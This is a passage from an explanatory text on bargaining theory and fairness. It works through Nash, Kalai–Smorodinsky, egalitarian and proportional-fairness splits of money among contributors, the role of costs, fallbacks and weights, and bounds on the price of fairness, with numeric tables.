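Binmore also reports a theorem that Alvin Roth published in 1979. Suppose we require only that everyone gain something, that units not matter and that independence hold. The solution must then maximise a *weighted* Nash product,

(D's gain)^w₁ × (E's gain)^w₂,

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂. Efficiency follows from these conditions, and the only effect of symmetry is to make the weights equal. In the tax example, a weight of 2 for E and 1 for D would pay E 60 and leave both with 40, which happens to be the egalitarian division.

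The theorem does not specify where the weights come from. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1972) used a weighted product for bargaining between people who are unsure of each other's preferences, and took the weights from the probabilities of the possible preferences. In another 1977 paper, Kalai showed that weights can represent numbers of people, so that a weight of 2 stands for two people with identical interests. Binmore calls the weights bargaining powers. A contributor could have a weight of 2 for any of these reasons, but they would not be equally good reasons to pay that person more.

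### How bargainers might reach it

Nash also supported his solution with a model of negotiation. Two people name their demands at the same time. Each receives what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. If both know exactly which demands are compatible, every efficient division in which both gain is an equilibrium, because anyone who asks for more gets nothing.

Nash therefore added a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. Raising a demand then lowers the chance of agreement, and a 1% raise is worthwhile as long as that chance falls by less than 1% of its value. In equilibrium, a 1% rise in either person's demand lowers the chance by 1%, so a small change that leaves it unaffected must raise one demand and lower the other by equal percentages. As the uncertainty shrinks, such changes become movements along the edge of the feasible set. The equilibrium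 approaches the division at which a small move along that edge gives one person a percentage gain equal to the other's percentage loss.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is closer to haggling. Two people take turns to make offers, and each rejection delays the agreement and reduces what it is worth to both of them by a constant factor δ. When D makes an offer, E will accept exactly δ times what E could get by making the next offer, and the same holds with the roles reversed. So if D's offer gives the pair (D₁, E₁) and E's gives (D₂, E₂), then E₁ = δE₂ and D₂ = δD₁. It follows that

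D₁ × E₁ = δ × D₁ × E₂ = D₂ × E₂.

The two offers have the same Nash product and lie on either side of the division that maximizes it. As δ approaches 1, both offers converge on that division. When two people share 100 without tax, whoever makes the first offer gets 52.6 if δ is 0.9 and 50.3 if δ is 0.99.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this kind of impatience with another incentive to settle, the risk that talks break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the incentive becomes negligible, provided one chooses the right fallback point. That point is what people would have after a breakdown if they settle for fear of one, and what they receive while the talks continue if they settle out of impatience.

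If A can keep earning a net 15 during the talks, the impatience model subtracts that 15 from A's payment in the Nash product, and A ends up with 30. If A can earn it only by leaving for good, it should be subtracted only to the extent that the talks are in real danger of breaking down. Otherwise the 15 is only a minimum for A's share, and it changes nothing because an equal split already gives each person 20. (With three people, Rubinstein's model has a single equilibrium only under further assumptions.) Bargaining theory therefore supports either version of the three-person split, depending on the facts of the negotiation.

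Observed settlements may not reveal which solution people follow. *Consistency of data with bargaining theories* (2014) compares Nash's solution with the egalitarian one and with the rule that maximises the sum of utilities. When the fallback point is fixed, any set of settlements that fits one of the three for some choice of utility functions also fits the other two for a suitable choice. But Nash's solution makes testable predictions when the fallback point varies.

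### Does a strong fallback deserve a reward?

Nash called the agreements his solution selects "fair bargains", but Binmore thinks the solution has no merit as an ethical concept. In his view, ethical decisions require comparing what different people gain, and Nash's axioms rule out such comparisons. He uses the solution only to predict what self-interested people would agree to, and considers it irrelevant whether anyone likes the outcome.

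John Rawls objected to basing justice on what each person could threaten. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes him as writing that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He was discussing the principles that govern a society's basic institutions, so it doesn't follow that colleagues splitting a fee must ignore each other's outside offers. But the objection also applies to smaller agreements. Brian Barry argued that if the fallback point reflects how strong the parties are, the result is only "justice as mutual advantage", which leaves little room for helping the weak.

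Predicting an outcome doesn't show that it is fair, since people can predict unfair outcomes just as accurately. A prediction can still give the group a practical reason to respect fallback payoffs, because A will leave if offered too little. In the three-person example, however, A would stay for any net payoff above 15, including 20, so the need to keep A does not explain why A should get 30 and B and C should give up 5 each.

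A better argument treats the 15 as a cost. The group already pays for A's time and materials, and by joining, A also gives up income that was available without the others. On this view cooperation has produced only 45, and sharing that equally rewards nobody for making threats. The argument also explains why Nash's solution would cut A's payment from 40 to 30 if A's outside offer disappeared the day before the agreement. Merit can't explain the cut, because A's work would be the same. But A would have given up less by joining, so the group would owe A less compensation.

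How convincing this is depends on where the outside offer comes from. Few people would object if A could earn 25 alone through skill. They might object if A owed the offer to a relative, or if B had no offers only because B could not afford to move to another city. Differences in patience are even harder to defend as a reason to pay one person more. In Rubinstein's model, if each delay costs one person 1% of the value of an agreement and the other 2%, the more patient person gets about two thirds of the money. An arbitrator who copied that outcome could pay a contributor with savings twice as much as an equally productive colleague whose rent is due.

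## Dividing a fixed sum of money: costs, fallback payoffs and weights

In bargaining models, an outside offer can act as a fallback payoff, and a difference in patience acts like a difference in weights. If utility is linear in money, a single formula gives the effect of each on a payment.

Suppose n people share a budget P. Person i has a cost cᵢ, a fallback payoff fᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and receives a payment pᵢ. Person i's gain over the fallback is gᵢ = pᵢ − cᵢ − fᵢ. The weighted criterion is to maximise Σᵢ wᵢ log gᵢ over payments that add up to P.

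An extra dollar for person i raises this sum by about wᵢ/gᵢ. If that number were larger for B than for A, moving a little money from A to B would raise the sum. At the maximum it must therefore be the same for everyone, so gains are proportional to weights. The gains also add up to the surplus, which is P minus everybody's costs and fallback payoffs. It follows that

paymentᵢ = costᵢ + fallbackᵢ + (wᵢ / sum of all weights) × surplus.

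Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, shows that when two people with fallbacks x and y share K, the person with fallback x and a fraction α of the total weight receives x + α(K − x − y). The formula fails if the two value money differently. In an example from *How to Add Apples and Pears* (Danthine and Navarro, 2010), two people with equal weights share 10 units of money. They get 5 each, but if one of them values a sum of money at its square root, that person gets only 3.33.

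The table applies the formula to A, B and C, who share 120.

| Assumptions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no fallbacks | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Equal weights, A's fallback of 15 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Weights of 50, 30 and 20, no fallbacks | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| Weights of 50, 30 and 20, A's fallback of 15 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 29 |
| Equal weights, costs and fallbacks ignored | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In the fourth row, for example, costs and A's fallback take up 75 of the budget. The rule splits the remaining 45 in the ratio 50:30:20, into 22.5, 13.5 and 9.

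With equal weights, people get back what they spent and what they gave up, then split the rest equally. Output doesn't appear in the formula, so the first two rows would not change if A had produced 20% of the accepted work and C had produced 50% at the same costs. B receives the most in both rows because B spent the most.

Paying in proportion to output gives A, B and C payments of 60, 36 and 24, which leave net payoffs of 50, 6 and 4. A transfer of 1 from A to C was enough to show that this split fails the unweighted test. Moving to net payoffs of 20 each would cut A's payoff by 60%, raise B's by 233% and raise C's by 400%, and these changes add up to +573%.

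### Why the rival solutions agree

As the example of D and E showed, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the same division when people split cash with no tax and no limits on individual payments. Any dollar that one person gives up goes to somebody else, so the gains always add up to the same surplus, and each person's maximum gain is the whole surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain, so here it gives everyone equal gains, as the egalitarian solution does. The Nash solution does too, because the product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy* (Chau and Elbassioni, 2015) uses this equivalence to study people who share hotel rooms and taxi rides.

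*Does Bargaining Matter in the Small Firm Matching Model?* (L'Haridon, Malherbet and Pérez-Duarte, 2010) models a firm and a worker bargaining over pay, where the worker's fallback is to keep looking for a job. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same wage if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the worker, but they diverge if workers are averse to risk. For plausible values, the Nash wage stays close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky wage, while the egalitarian wage differs much more.

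Herrero and Villar (2009), in *The Rights Egalitarian Solution for NTU Sharing Problems*, start from a rule that gives everyone what they have a right to plus an equal share of whatever remains, which is the same form as the unweighted formula. They extend it to cases where people can't simply transfer value to one another and get two rules. For sharing a surplus, these are the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions.

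The utilitarian rule ranks all divisions of the cash equally, because net payoffs add up to 60 whether A receives the whole surplus or none of it.

When a group splits cash, its payments therefore depend much less on which bargaining solution it chooses than on which costs it counts, which fallback payoffs it uses and how it sets the weights.

### Which costs count

In bargaining theory, a cost counts only if the person could still avoid it by not taking part. If B's 30 includes 18 for a software licence that B bought last year and would have had anyway, only 12 of B's cost counts. The surplus rises to 78 and the payments become 36, 38 and 46, so B receives 12 less than before.

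Timing matters for the same reason. If the three negotiate only after finishing the work, they have already spent the 60. Without an agreement, A would be 10 out of pocket, B 30 and C 20, so every dollar of payment is a gain and the unweighted criterion gives each 40. That leaves A with a net 30 and B with a net 10. With a budget of 84, the payments would be 28 each. B could foresee a loss of 2 and would refuse to start, although the project would have earned the group 24 more than it cost. A group that wants to cover costs should therefore agree to do so before anyone spends money.

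People sometimes take past contributions into account when they divide money. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, had pairs of players take turns making offers about how to divide their combined contributions. These contributions had no value outside the pair, so standard theory predicts that the size of each player's contribution won't affect the split. Some players earned their contributions in a contest that took real effort, while others got theirs at random. Random contributions had no effect on the split. Players who had earned the larger contribution got a larger share, but only when they made the offer.

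Brekke and colleagues tested loss aversion as an explanation. In their model, people feel any share smaller than their contribution as a loss, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. If losses count double and delay costs almost nothing, a player who brought 60% of the money ends up with about 60% of it, and a player who brought all of it ends up with about 75%. The experiment only partly supports the model, since responders who had contributed more got no more. But it does suggest that B might resist a payment of 40 even though B can't get the 30 back.

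An avoidable cost may not deserve full repayment either. If B works carelessly and spends 39 instead of 30, the surplus falls to 51 and the payments become 27, 56 and 37. B's payment rises by 6, so B bears only 3 of the 9 wasted, and A and C bear 3 each. Exaggerating costs raises a member's payment in the same way. In a group of ten with equal weights, a careless member would bear only a tenth of the waste.

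To limit this, the group can repay a standard cost, such as the going rate for the job, instead of the actual one. If a competent person could do B's part for 20, the payments become 33.3, 43.3 and 43.3, and B nets 3.3 after spending 30. This seems reasonable if B was careless, but harsh if B spent more because of a disability or took on the part nobody else wanted. Moulin's principle of compensation would apply in those two cases. The criterion uses only the amount of the cost, so the group has to decide which case applies.

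The value of people's time can easily enter the formula twice. If A charges for hours at the rate A would earn elsewhere, A's cost is 25 instead of 10, because it already includes the 15 that A gives up by joining. Also counting that 15 as a fallback payoff would raise A's payment from 40 to 50 and cut the others' to 40 and 30.

### What counts as a fallback

A's fallback of 15 raises A's payment by only 10, from 30 to 40, because it also reduces the surplus by 15, a third of which would have gone to A. With equal weights, each extra dollar of fallback raises a person's payment by about 67 cents when three people split the money and by 50 cents when two do.

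In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich found that bargainers in experiments responded to changes in their own and their opponent's fallback payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. In a later experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had people earn their fallbacks by doing a repetitive task. In some pairs, both people then made a single demand at the same time, while other pairs could exchange offers freely until time ran out. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the money, so that person would lose by accepting an equal split.

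The response was weakest when people made simultaneous demands and an equal split would have given both at least their fallback. It came close to the prediction only when people could exchange offers freely and an equal split would have given one of them less than their fallback. Even then, some people accept an equal split. The 2017 paper describes an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which some bargainers had a fallback of about four fifths of the money, yet many pairs divided it equally. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more.

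These results describe what people do, which may not be fair. But they suggest that a group that left A's 15 out of the formula wouldn't be asking anything unusual of A.

The impatience model has already given a theoretical reason to leave out a payoff that A can earn only by leaving for good. Brekke and colleagues show how such an offer differs from a fallback payoff, using two people who share 80. If each gets 20 when they fail to agree, they are bargaining over the other 40. If instead one of them can walk away with 20, doing so leaves the other with nothing, and the remaining 60 is lost. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that economists had often naively treated such offers as fallback payoffs. They predicted that an offer elsewhere affects the deal only if the person would otherwise leave, and in their experiment this prediction performed well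 against the usual one. Brekke and colleagues later found the same pattern with more extreme offers, whether people had earned them or received them at random.

On this view, an outside offer only sets a minimum for someone's payoff, and A's 15 is too low to matter. A larger offer, such as one that let A net 25 alone, would matter under either treatment, but to different degrees.

| Treatment of A's 25 | A | B | C |
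|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback payoff, with the remaining surplus split equally | 46.7 | 41.7 | 31.7 |
| Minimum net payoff for A | 35 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

When the 25 is a minimum, A gets just enough to stay, and B and C split the rest of the gain. Keeping the group together doesn't require paying A the extra 11.7, so that payment needs a different reason, such as the earlier argument that income given up by joining is a cost.

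### Where the weights come from

A group can set the weights by contribution if it wants contribution to affect pay, or by hours, seniority or need. In this table all fallbacks are zero, and only the weights change.

| Basis for the weights | Weights (A:B:C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1:1:1 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Output | 50:30:20 | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| Hours, if the costs are all time at one hourly rate | 10:30:20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
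| Seniority, if B has twice the standing of the others | 1:2:1 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Need, if C has twice the need of the others | 1:1:2 | 25 | 45 | 50 |

Each row passes the percentage test with its own weights. In the output row, the net payoffs are 30, 18 and 12. Moving 1 from A to B lowers A's net payoff by 3.3% and raises B's by 5.6%. These changes cancel out when multiplied by the weights, 50 for A and 30 for B. With equal weights, the changes would have a positive sum and the division would fail the test.

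As in Kelly's network model, almost any division is proportionally fair for some choice of weights. For cash, those weights are the net payoffs, provided everyone has something left after costs. Payments of 60, 36 and 24 are proportionally fair with weights of 50, 6 and 4. Anyone who defends these payments as proportionally fair has to explain why A should count more than eight times as much as B, and that explanation must come from a view about what people deserve.

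Several of these weights count something the formula already covers. Weighting by hours reimburses B for 30 worth of time, then gives B half the surplus for spending that time. This is the same as paying in proportion to cost, so B receives more the longer the work takes. Seniority often raises what a person can earn elsewhere, so it may already affect the fallback. With output weights and A's fallback, A receives 47.5, partly because A is productive in the group and partly because A would be productive alone. Rewarding both may be right, but the group should know that it may be rewarding the same skill twice.

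One clear advantage of output weights over equal weights is that nobody gains by dividing one job between two people. Suppose two people do C's work, each at a cost of 10. With equal weights, the surplus of 60 splits into four shares of 15, so the pair receives 50, whereas C alone received 40. With output weights, each has a weight of 10 and receives 16, so the pair receives 32, the same as C alone. A group that uses equal weights must therefore decide who counts as a separate contributor.

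Equal weights are easier to defend when the contributions depend on one another. If A's work would be worthless without C's, the 50% and 20% may reflect only how the client happened to measure the output. Dividing the surplus equally may then be more honest than relying on a false measurement.

The choice of weights matters more when the surplus is larger. With a budget of 66, the payments would be 13, 31.8 and 21.2 under output weights, and 12, 32 and 22 under equal weights. With a budget of 660, they would be 310, 210 and 140 under output weights, and 210, 230 and 220 under equal weights. As the budget grows, the shares of the budget under output weights approach proportional pay, and those under equal weights approach equal pay. People who disagree about what each of them deserves can therefore work together easily on a job that barely covers its costs, then quarrel if it turns out to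 be very profitable.

Economists who use unequal weights usually don't mean them to measure what each person deserves. Gerchak, like Binmore, treats them as power, and discusses using them to divide profits between a manufacturer and a retailer. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) bases them on perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest change people notice is a fixed fraction of what is already there. The paper applies this to changes in payoff and shows how two people could approach a weighted Nash solution, with weights that depend on each person's threshold for noticing a change. Two people might then get unequal shares only because their thresholds differ.

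### Caps and minimum payments

Caps on individual payments complicate the formula only slightly. If the client won't pay B more than 40, B gets 40 and the others divide the remaining 80 by the same method. Subtracting their combined costs of 30 leaves 50 to share, so A receives 35 and C receives 45. If this pushed someone else over a cap, the group would pay that person the cap too and divide the remainder again.

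A person's contribution can be used as a cap on their payment or as a weight, and the results are very different. Economists have studied this for bankruptcies, where creditors' claims add up to more than the estate. Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, derived several old division rules from bargaining solutions. Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015), in *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, give an example with an estate of 100 and claims of 20, 70 and 110. If the claims are caps, Nash's solution pays 20, 40 and 40. Everyone gets the same amount, or their full claim if that is smaller, a rule that Maimonides proposed in the 12th century. If the claims are weights, the payments are 10, 35 and 55, in proportion to the claims.

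Caps also make the bargaining solutions give different payments, as with the earlier cap of 45 on B's payment. In the bankruptcy example, the three creditors can receive at most 20, 70 and 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution pays them 10.5, 36.8 and 52.6. The strict egalitarian solution pays each creditor 20 and leaves 40 unspent, since the smallest claimant can't receive more.

A cap can even decide the whole division. If the client refused to pay any contributor more than their share of accepted output, the caps would be 60, 36 and 24, which add up to 120. Paying in proportion to output would then be proportionally fair with any weights, because nobody's payment could rise. Checking the payer's terms first might therefore save a group from arguing over weights that make no difference.

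Chau and Elbassioni discuss a lower limit on what each person pays towards a shared cost. Suppose two travellers would each pay 100 for a room alone, a third would pay 10, and all three could share a room for 100. Together they save 110. If they split the saving equally, the first two pay 63.3 each and the third receives 26.7. If no one can receive money, the third stays free and the others pay 50 each. Chau and Elbassioni prove that nobody is paid to join a stable group, because the other members would do better without anyone they had to pay. In this example, the first two could share a room without the third for no more than 50 each.

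### When the budget is too small

The formula requires a positive surplus. With A's fallback, the group needs at least 75 to cover everyone. If the budget is exactly 75, the only payments that everyone would accept are 25, 30 and 20. Every gain is then zero, so no division is proportionally fair. With less than 75, every division leaves somebody worse off than having no agreement, and the bargaining problem has no solution. (If the budget doesn't even cover costs, the group has a loss to share, which takes a different kind of rule.)

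Putting a negative surplus into the formula, as the rule that Herrero and Villar extend allows, spreads the shortfall equally. With a budget of 69, the payments would be 23, 28 and 18, each 2 less than the person needs. A would do better working alone, and B and C would do better staying at home.

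## Comparison with equal payoffs and with the largest total

When a group splits cash with no tax or caps, proportional fairness and max-min fairness give the same division, and the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions equally. The rules differ when raising one person's payoff lowers the others' total by more or less than that person gains. In the two-link network, for example, the utilitarian rule gives the long flow nothing, proportional fairness gives it a third of a link's capacity, and max-min fairness gives it half.

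### One formula for all three rules

A single formula produces all three answers. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace it to Atkinson, an economist who in 1970 adapted a measure of aversion to risk into a measure of aversion to inequality. The planner picks a number α, which is zero or more, and maximises

Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α),

or Σᵢ log uᵢ if α is 1. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum of payoffs, which gives the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 it gives proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit the chosen division approaches max-min fairness.

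A small gain for someone with payoff u adds to this sum at the rate 1/u^α. If one person has half the payoff of another, a unit for the poorer person counts as much as 2^α units for the richer one. That is one unit at α = 0, two at α = 1, four at α = 2 and over a thousand at α = 10. So α measures how much of the richer person's payoff the planner would give up to raise the poorer person's by one unit. The percentage test changes accordingly. On a convex set, the best division u∗ is the one for which

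Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ∗)/(uᵢ∗)^α ≤ 0 for every feasible u.

Network engineers use the same idea. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) adopted a definition of fairness that generalises proportional fairness and can come arbitrarily close to max-min fairness. They showed that protocols can reach such divisions using only information available at the two ends of a connection.

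In the two-link network, the best rate x for the long flow satisfies 1/x^α = 2/(1 − x)^α, so x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)).

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| No limit (max-min) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

When round-trip times are equal, Kelly's model of TCP settles at the α = 2 rates, because the packet-loss probability then corresponds to 1/x². In that case, TCP leans further towards equality than proportional fairness does.

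For A, B and C, any α above zero gives net payoffs proportional to weight^(1/α), so the choice of α changes the split only when their weights differ. The table shows the payments with output weights of 50, 30 and 20 and no fallbacks.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| 2 | 34.9 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
| No limit | 30 | 50 | 40 |

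An α below 1 makes differences in net payoff larger than the weights imply, and an α above 1 makes them smaller. Someone with twice the weight gets exactly twice the net payoff only at α = 1, which is proportional fairness. This is a practical reason to prefer proportional fairness when a group has already agreed on the weights.

### Money that two people value differently

Suppose F and G share 120, have no costs, and get nothing if they fail to agree. G values a payment of x at x, but F values it at √x. On the utility scale Nash used, this makes F averse to risk. A coin toss for 120 is worth as much to F as 30 for certain, and as much to G as 60 for certain.

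Proportional fairness maximises the product of the payoffs, √x × (120 − x), which gives F 40 and G 80. A 1% rise in F's payment raises F's payoff by about 0.5%, so F's percentage gain from a small transfer equals G's percentage loss when F has half as much money as G. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution pays F 45.8. Max-min fairness equalises the payoffs, √x and 120 − x, and pays F 109.5. The utilitarian rule maximises the total payoff and pays F only 0.25, because each further dollar would add less to F's payoff than it takes from G's.

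These last two payments depend on the scale. The numbers 10√x and 100√x describe F's choices, including choices between gambles, exactly as well as √x does.

| Payment to F | F's payoff is √x | F's payoff is 10√x | F's payoff is 100√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian rule | 0.25 | 25 | 120 |
| Proportional fairness | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Max-min fairness | 109.5 | 49.6 | 1.4 |

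Whether the utilitarian rule or max-min fairness gives F more depends on the scale of the utilities. The max-min split even depends on the currency unit. If both people counted their money in cents and F's utility were still the square root of the amount, F would receive 118.9 dollars instead of 109.5.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of payoffs in bargaining theory. In one, payoffs are numbers without concrete meaning, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit this view. In the other, payoffs measure something real, such as willingness to pay, as the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require. Scale invariance lets a group divide things without settling how F's satisfaction compares with G's.

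Proportional fairness also ignores comparisons between payoffs that people can make. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) note in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that payoffs have a common unit in many applications, such as years of healthy life in organ transplantation or minutes of delay in air traffic. Suppose two groups of patients share 12 doses of a drug, and each dose adds one year of life in the first group and three in the second. Proportional fairness gives each group 6 doses, and would still do so if a dose added thirty years in the second. Max-min fairness gives the first group 9 doses and the second 3, so that both gain nine years. The utilitarian rule gives all 12 to the second group. A health service that knows these figures has good reason to want a rule that takes them into account.

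### Paying cautious people less

Because F is averse to risk, F receives 40 instead of the 60 that F would receive with G's attitude to risk, even though the money is certain. If F were more cautious still and valued x at its fourth root, F would receive only 24.

This makes sense as a prediction about bargaining, since someone who fears losing the deal will settle for less. It is much harder to defend as a fair way to pay colleagues. People may be cautious because they have little to fall back on, and then the rule pays less to those who can least afford it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same fault to a lesser degree. Max-min fairness doesn't reliably protect cautious people either. It pays F more than G when F's payoff is √x, but it would leave F with almost nothing on the third scale.

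A group can avoid the problem by measuring net payoffs in money, as in the example of A, B and C. F and G then get 60 each. The group can still account for some differences in what a payment is worth. D and E, for instance, could count what remains after tax, because the tax takes money from E regardless of how E feels about risk. The case is harder if √x describes how quickly F runs out of useful things to do with money. It might be reasonable to pay less to someone who already has plenty, but the criterion gives the same split whether the curve comes from wealth or from worry about risk.

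### Nearer the total or nearer equality?

With two people, the Nash solution always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones, as F's 40 lies between 0.25 and 109.5. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argues that it is more like the utilitarian solution than the egalitarian one. Whenever the Nash solution gives two people equal payoffs, those payoffs also have the largest total, but it can have the largest total without giving equal payoffs. When D and E could choose an arrangement worth 100 to D and 70 to E, that arrangement was both the Nash solution and the utilitarian one, although equal gains of about 77 were available. This can happen only where the set of options has a sharp corner. If the boundary is a smooth curve, the Nash solution has the largest total only when it also gives equal payoffs.

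Another argument applies when two people's maximum payoffs are both scaled to 1. Rachmilevitch's halfway point between equal payoffs and the largest total is the rule that maximises the average of the total and the lowest payoff. This rule gives a gain for the worse-off person twice the weight of an equal gain for the better-off person. Under proportional fairness, the relative weight is the better-off person's payoff divided by the worse-off person's. This ratio is never above 2, because the Nash solution, which proportional fairness selects, gives each person at least half of their maximum. Proportional fairness therefore favours the worse-off person no more than the halfway rule does, and falls between that rule and the utilitarian one.

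With both maximums scaled to 1, the utilitarian rule pays F 30, while equal payoffs and the halfway rule both pay F 45.8. For F and G, the theorem therefore shows only that F's payment of 40 lies between these two amounts.

In 2023 Rachmilevitch published a different test, under which the Nash solution can fall on either side. It uses the rate at which a person's payoff rises per extra unit of money, divided by that payoff. This number is the same for both people at the Nash solution. The solution counts as nearer to equality if the number is above 1 and nearer to the largest total if it is below 1. For F and G the number is 1.5 if the unit of money is the whole $120, but only 0.0125 if it is a dollar. So the result of this test also depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with fairness.

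With three people, proportional fairness may not give everyone a payoff between those from the other two rules. Suppose three people share $120 and value each dollar at 3, 2 and 1. Proportional fairness pays them $40 each, for payoffs of 120, 80 and 40. The utilitarian rule gives all the money to the first person, and equalizing payoffs gives each person a payoff of about 65, so the second person does better under proportional fairness than under either of the other rules.

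*Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* considers the requirement that, when the options expand, the lowest payoff can fall only if the total rises, and the total can fall only if the lowest payoff rises. According to the abstract, the Nash solution is the only one that meets this requirement and some standard axioms for two people, but no solution meets them all for three or more.

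### The price of fairness

In the year to September 2008, delays cost US airlines an estimated 10 billion dollars in direct operating costs. Researchers have designed schedules that would cut the total cost, but the authorities have adopted very few of them, apparently because some airlines would lose by the change. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, start from this case and ask how much of the total a fair rule gives up. Their measure is

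price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

In the two-link network the largest total is 2, so the price is 17% for proportional fairness and 25% for max-min fairness.

"The Price of Fairness" (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) gives upper bounds on the fraction of the largest possible total payoff that is lost by choosing a fair split. The bounds hold when the set of possible payoffs is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, and everyone has the same maximum payoff. With n people, the loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

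| People | Largest loss, proportional fairness | Largest loss, max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The proof for proportional fairness begins with the percentage test. We scale the payoffs so that everyone's maximum is 1, and let u∗ be the fair division. Under this test, Σᵢ uᵢ/uᵢ∗ ≤ n for every feasible division u. In other words, if we weight each person's payoff by 1/uᵢ∗, no feasible division has a weighted total above n. The points with a weighted total of exactly n form a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the set of feasible divisions at u∗ and has the whole set on one side.

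The largest total that this surface allows comes from spending the budget of n on the cheapest people first, bringing each up to 1. Suppose the budget covers T of them. Their prices average n/T, so their payoffs in the fair division average at least T/n, and together they get at least T²/n there. Each of the other n − T people gets at least 1/n, because giving one person the maximum and the rest nothing is also feasible, and its cost, 1/uᵢ∗, can't exceed n. The fair total is therefore at least (T² + n − T)/n. As a fraction of T this is

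T/n + 1/T − 1/n,

which is smallest at T = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n. With four people, for example, T is 2 and the fair total is at least 1.5, or 75% of the largest total.

Ordinary networks can lose this much. If we add a second long flow to the two-link network, proportional fairness gives each short flow 1/2 and each long flow 1/4. The total is 1.5 out of a possible 2, a loss of exactly 25%. A chain of ten links with ten short flows and ninety long ones reaches the limit of 81% for a hundred users. For max-min fairness with nine users, the worst case is a chain of five links with five short flows and four long ones. Each flow gets 1/5, so the total is 1.8 out of a possible 5.

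The limit for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a perfect square. For other n, T can't be both √n and a whole number, so the proof in effect splits one person in two and gives each half a different price. Cao and colleagues corrected this and found the exact limits. For two people the loss is at most 6.7%, while the older formula gave 8.6%. In the worst case, either person could get up to 100, maximizing the total gives them 100 and about 27, and proportional fairness gives them about 68 and 50. For three people the exact limit is 16.7%, and the two-link network loses exactly that much.

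These limits describe the worst possible set of options, and actual losses may be far smaller. Still, they show that how far the planner goes towards equality matters for large groups. The 2012 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues covers every value of α. In the worst case, the fraction of the largest total that survives shrinks roughly as n^(−α/(α+1)), which is 1/√n for proportional fairness, and roughly as 1/n for max-min fairness. The paper also measures how much the person with the lowest payoff loses when the planner picks a low α. On a chain of a hundred links with one long flow, that flow gets 1/2 of a link's capacity under max-min fairness, 1/11 at α = 2 and 1/101 under proportional fairness.

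### When one person could gain far more than the others

The losses can be larger when people's maximum payoffs differ. In the machine example, A could use all 100 hours a week and B at most 10. Under the proportionally fair rota the machine runs for about 55 hours a week, so it stands idle for 45% of the time it could have run. This is almost exactly the worst loss possible for two people with these maximum payoffs, according to the formula of Cao and colleagues.

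As one person's maximum payoff grows much larger than everyone else's, the most that proportional fairness can lose approaches 1 − 1/n of the largest possible total, or 89% for nine people. This happens when all nine take equal turns with something that is valuable to only one of them. The limit is the same for max-min fairness as these papers apply it, after scaling everyone's payoffs to the same maximum.

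The loss in total payoff can be even larger when the options are indivisible. If A and B had to choose a single schedule for the machine, the one with the largest product of payoffs would use 15 of the 100 hours. Bertsimas and colleagues show that without convexity the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two people, when sharing a resource makes it nearly worthless to both.

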